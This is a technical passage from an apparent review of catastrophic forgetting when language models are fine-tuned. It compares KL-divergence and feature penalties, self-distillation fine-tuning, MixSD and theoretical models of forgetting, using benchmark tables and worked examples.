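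### Why new inputs can reveal damage to old tasks

The divergence on new inputs says nothing directly about old ones, but the two are connected through the weights. In the linearised model from the first section, with no penalty on the weights, training on B moves the weights only along B's own gradients. The change in A's outputs is then a fixed function of the change in B's:

```
Δf_A = K_AB K_BB⁻¹ Δf_B
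```

For a given pair of tasks, the two matrices stay the same, so a larger change on B generally means more damage to A. In the two-weight example, the output on A changes exactly as much as the output on B when B's input is (1, 0), but doesn't change when B's input is (1, −1). The relation between divergence and forgetting can therefore be strong within one pair of tasks and still differ between pairs. The five methods tested on the small network were all compared on the same pair of tasks.

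One also cannot predict from a single divergence which old abilities will suffer. In *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one model fine-tuned on mathematics improved from 73.9% to 84.3% on a mathematics benchmark but fell from 62.9% to 58.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 81.6% to 74.5% on logic puzzles. The largest losses were on tasks at an intermediate distance from the training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that such tasks are close enough for training to affect them but not similar enough to benefit.

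Learning a new task can also require a large change in the model's predictions. If the old model gave the only correct answer a probability of 0.001, any model that always answers correctly has a KL(new‖old) of at least 6.9 nats on that prompt. This change need not harm any other ability. Divergence is most informative for comparing methods when they solve the new task equally well and many different answers count as correct.

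### Penalties on internal features

Between weights and predictions lie the network's hidden activations, or features. A feature-level penalty adds a term such as

```
(μ/M) Σ_m ‖ h_new(x_m) − h_old(x_m) ‖²
```

where h(x) is the activation vector at a chosen layer, x_1 to x_M are anchor inputs and μ is the strength. Like a function-space penalty, it needs inputs. But like a weight penalty, it resists changes that have no effect on the output. In the model f(x) = a·b·x, the hidden feature is a·x. Moving from a = b = 1 to (2, 0.5) leaves the function unchanged but doubles the feature, so the penalty opposes a harmless move. Moving to (1, 1.5) raises every output by half and leaves the feature as it was, so the penalty does not oppose this at all. Protecting the old function therefore requires freezing the later layers or penalising the output as well.

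The activation distances in the table above predicted forgetting about as well as the better weight distances and far worse than the KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues found that activations drifted in every method, but the relation between drift and forgetting differed between methods. Comparing features is more informative when the comparison ignores the exact activation values. Using random Wikipedia paragraphs, they compared which texts lay close together inside each model before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means no change, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and supervised fine-tuning 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. These scores measure drift after training, and a penalty that forced features to stay close might behave differently.

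### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many tasks come only with examples of good responses. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this case. It relies on the fact that a language model can often do a new task when its prompt contains an example. The same model plays two roles, as a teacher that sees a demonstration and a student that does not:

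1. Take a question and an expert's demonstration of how to answer it.
2. Have the student write its own response from the question alone.
3. Compute the student's next-token probabilities at every position of that response.
4. Compute the teacher's probabilities at the same positions. The teacher's prompt also contains the demonstration and a request to answer in its own words.
5. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, treating the teacher's as constants.
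6. Move the teacher's weights a small way towards the student's, by 1% to 5% of the difference.

The student learns to behave without the demonstration the way the model already behaves with it. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of examples without a demonstration and all of them with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for supervised fine-tuning.

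Shenfeld and colleagues tested SDFT on the same kinds of chemistry and tool-use data as before, and on medical questions. The table gives accuracy on the new task and the average over six older benchmarks (per cent):

| Method | Chemistry, new | Chemistry, old | Tool use, new | Tool use, old | Medical, new | Medical, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
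| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| The same, then distillation from the old model | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT learned each new task better than supervised fine-tuning did and lost at most one point on the old benchmarks. When one model learned the three tasks in sequence, SDFT maintained performance on the earlier tasks, while supervised fine-tuning lost performance on each task once training on the next began. SDFT was also better at teaching facts about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. On questions that depended on these facts only indirectly, SDFT scored 98% and supervised fine-tuning 80%.

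Which order of the KL divergence works better is less settled. Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT from KL(student‖teacher), but report in one sentence, without giving numbers, that KL(teacher‖student) worked best. Their pseudocode still gives the gradient for KL(student‖teacher). The student generates the response in either case, so the order only affects how the student's and teacher's probabilities for each token are compared. KL(teacher‖student) may work better because it strongly corrects the student for giving almost no probability to a token that the demonstration makes likely.

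SDFT takes about four times as long to train as supervised fine-tuning, and its results depend on how well the model learns from its prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model but led by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model. It struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first, which requires moving far from the old distribution.

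### Explicit penalties and methods that only stay close

Neither SDFT nor reinforcement learning without a penalty has a loss term that compares the model's predictions with the old model's. SDFT's teacher starts as the old model but follows the student, and freezing it gave worse results. Both methods tend to stay close to the old model because of where their training text or targets come from. The gradient of a function-space penalty grows as predictions drift from a fixed reference, so the penalty can pull the model back after it has moved.

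The third row of the table above shows the effect of such a pull applied after forgetting has occurred, a procedure called re-invocation. It first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations and then trains it to match the original model on general prompts. This recovered between 45% and 81% of the lost accuracy on old benchmarks and changed accuracy on the new tasks by at most 0.2 points. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the same pull during fine-tuning, when a penalty is normally applied.

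*MIXSD* (2026) introduces a method that looks like a way to choose training text but contains an explicit penalty. A frozen copy of the base model writes the training responses one token at a time. At each position, with probability 1 − λ, the token comes from the model with the new fact in its prompt. With probability λ, it comes from the model without the fact. The student then trains on the finished text with the ordinary supervised loss. Averaged over the choice of token, the loss at each position is

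```
(1−λ) · CE(p_informed, p_new) + λ · CE(p_old, p_new)
```

where p_informed is the distribution with the fact in the prompt and CE is the cross-entropy. Since CE(p_old, p_new) is KL(old‖new) plus a constant, the second term is a function-space penalty, with partial responses to the new prompts as its anchors. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears, and only the familiar wording of the training text keeps the model close to its old self.

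The main test taught Qwen3 models invented facts about people and places. The table shows recall of these facts and the average over five general benchmarks (per cent):

| Method | 1.7B, recall | 1.7B, general | 4B, recall | 4B, general | 8B, recall | 8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 56.5 | 0 | 82.6 | 0 | 72.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99 | 14.3 | 100 | 43.2 | 100 | 46.1 |
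| On-policy self-distillation | 99 | 5.1 | 100 | 60.6 | 99 | 61.8 |
| MixSD, λ = 0 | 96 | 8.6 | 99 | 76.4 | 100 | 66.7 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 97 | 40.3 | 89 | 77.5 | 97 | 72.4 |

Like SDFT, on-policy self-distillation trains on the student's own responses. MixSD trains only on text generated by the frozen model, yet it forgot less at every model size. On the two larger models, MixSD achieved most of its improvement over supervised fine-tuning without the penalty (λ = 0). On the smallest, MixSD without the penalty scored below supervised fine-tuning on the general benchmarks (8.6% against 14.3%), so it improved on supervised fine-tuning only with the penalty. Raising λ to 0.7 cut recall to between 71% and 85%.

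*MIXSD* also reports that forgetting correlated only weakly with the squared length of the weight change (0.02 to 0.34), but more strongly with a ratio that measures how far the change lies along directions with high Fisher information (0.56 to 0.82). The Fisher estimate used examples from the same five benchmarks that measured forgetting, which favours the ratio, but the result is consistent with the argument for penalising changes to important weights more heavily.

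### Outside tests of self-distillation

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested SDFT on four models. They also proposed a variant, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), in which the teacher still sees the correct response but both models read that response instead of one the student wrote. The table gives the average accuracy on four new tasks, and the average over five old benchmarks after training on tool use (per cent):

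| Model | New, supervised | New, SDFT | New, GCD | Old, before | Old, supervised | Old, SDFT | Old, GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.9 | 63.7 | 70.7 | 64.4 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.9 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.5 | 41.4 | 71.1 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71.2 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 59.1 | 61.2 |

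(The paper reports an average of 66.4 for SDFT on the first model, but its four scores average 63.7.) SDFT learned less than supervised fine-tuning on every model. It kept the old abilities best on three of the four, but this may be partly because it learned so little. With SDFT, the Llama model's average on old abilities did not change, but its tool-use accuracy fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. GCD learned more than supervised fine-tuning and retained only slightly more, so softer targets on text the model didn't write do little against forgetting. Zhu and colleagues also found that GCD was more accurate with KL(teacher‖student) than with KL(student‖teacher).

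Wang and colleagues tested SDPO, a relative of SDFT whose teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt instead of a demonstration. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster than GRPO at first, reaching 56.4% on mathematics compared with GRPO's 44.7%. After all four tasks, its mathematics score was 34.4%, close to the 32.7% before any training, and its tool-use score had fallen from 48.9% to 9.9%. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, the model collapsed during the third task. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

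After training on mathematics alone, GRPO and SDPO were almost level, averaging 64.5% and 64.3% over ten benchmarks. The damage accumulated over successive tasks, as one would expect from a method with no fixed reference. This shows that training on the model's own samples is not sufficient to prevent forgetting, though SDFT may not fail in the same way, since it kept its abilities over a three-task sequence.

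Wang and colleagues also prove that a self-distillation target drifts further from the old model than its accuracy requires. In the earlier example, the old model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one 0.2. If a demonstration of the third answer produces a teacher with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.75 and 0.05, the teacher is right 95% of the time and its divergence from the old model is 1.19 nats. Scaling up the old probabilities of all three correct answers until they total 95% gives a divergence of only 0.09. The difference of 1.10 equals the teacher's divergence from this rescaled distribution, and the theorem shows that this equality always holds. The theorem covers only drift on the new prompts, so it implies extra forgetting only to the extent that this drift predicts forgetting.

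### Theories of forgetting in post-training

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that mixes an old behaviour O and a new behaviour N, each a probability distribution over outputs. The model already represents both perfectly and has only to choose the share β that it gives to O. Supervised fine-tuning on new data minimises the divergence of the model from N. If the two behaviours do not overlap, this is

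```
KL(N ‖ βO + (1−β)N) = log 1/(1−β)
```

It is 0.69 at β = 0.5, 0.11 at β = 0.1 and zero only at β = 0. Training therefore removes the old behaviour entirely, even though keeping it would need no extra capacity. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove the same for behaviours that overlap. They contrast this with the opposite order, KL(model‖target), where the target is a mixture that gives O a share α. The best β is then α, and an old behaviour that is already correct barely changes if it is well separated from the new one.

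The contrast comes more from the target than from the order, because only the second objective includes the old behaviour in its target. If its target were N alone, the divergence would be infinite for every β above zero. Conversely, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a fraction λ of the supervised data comes from O, supervised fine-tuning keeps β = λ exactly. The model also has no prompts. In a real language model, old and new behaviours often belong to different prompts, and learning one need not take probability from the other unless the weights connect them.

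The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters for sampling. With KL(model‖target), the training text comes from the model, which may hardly ever produce the old behaviour. If the model produces it with probability β = 0.01, a batch of 64 samples contains none of it 53% of the time, and the update is based only on new behaviour. Replacing 5% of the samples with examples of the old behaviour lowers that chance to 2%, and reweighting by factors of at most 1.05 keeps the average gradient correct.

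With SDFT, the student provably reaches the same share of old behaviour as the demonstration-conditioned teacher, provided that training starts close enough to that state. The student therefore retains old behaviour if the teacher does, which the theorem assumes. The proof uses KL(student‖teacher), which worked less well in practice than the reverse order.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, treat reasoning as a path through a graph. Easy steps connect similar statements, and a few difficult steps connect different groups of statements. The self-distillation teacher sees a hint that lists only the difficult steps, while supervised fine-tuning trains on a complete correct path. They prove that the hint changes the weights only where a listed step begins. On a path of ten steps, two of them difficult, self-distillation adjusts two choices and supervised fine-tuning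 adjusts ten. In their theory, supervised fine-tuning forgets because the other eight adjustments may overwrite easy steps that an earlier task needs.

This result depends on Uemura and Suzuki's assumption that related tasks agree on every difficult step and compete only over easy ones, which self-distillation leaves unchanged. They justify this by pointing out that language models reuse the same internal processes across similar tasks. The theory also needs a pretrained model that usually reaches the right points for the difficult steps by itself. Its guarantee for learning a new task includes an error term for cases where the model does not. Self-distillation does not reduce that term because it leaves the steps that cause the error unchanged.
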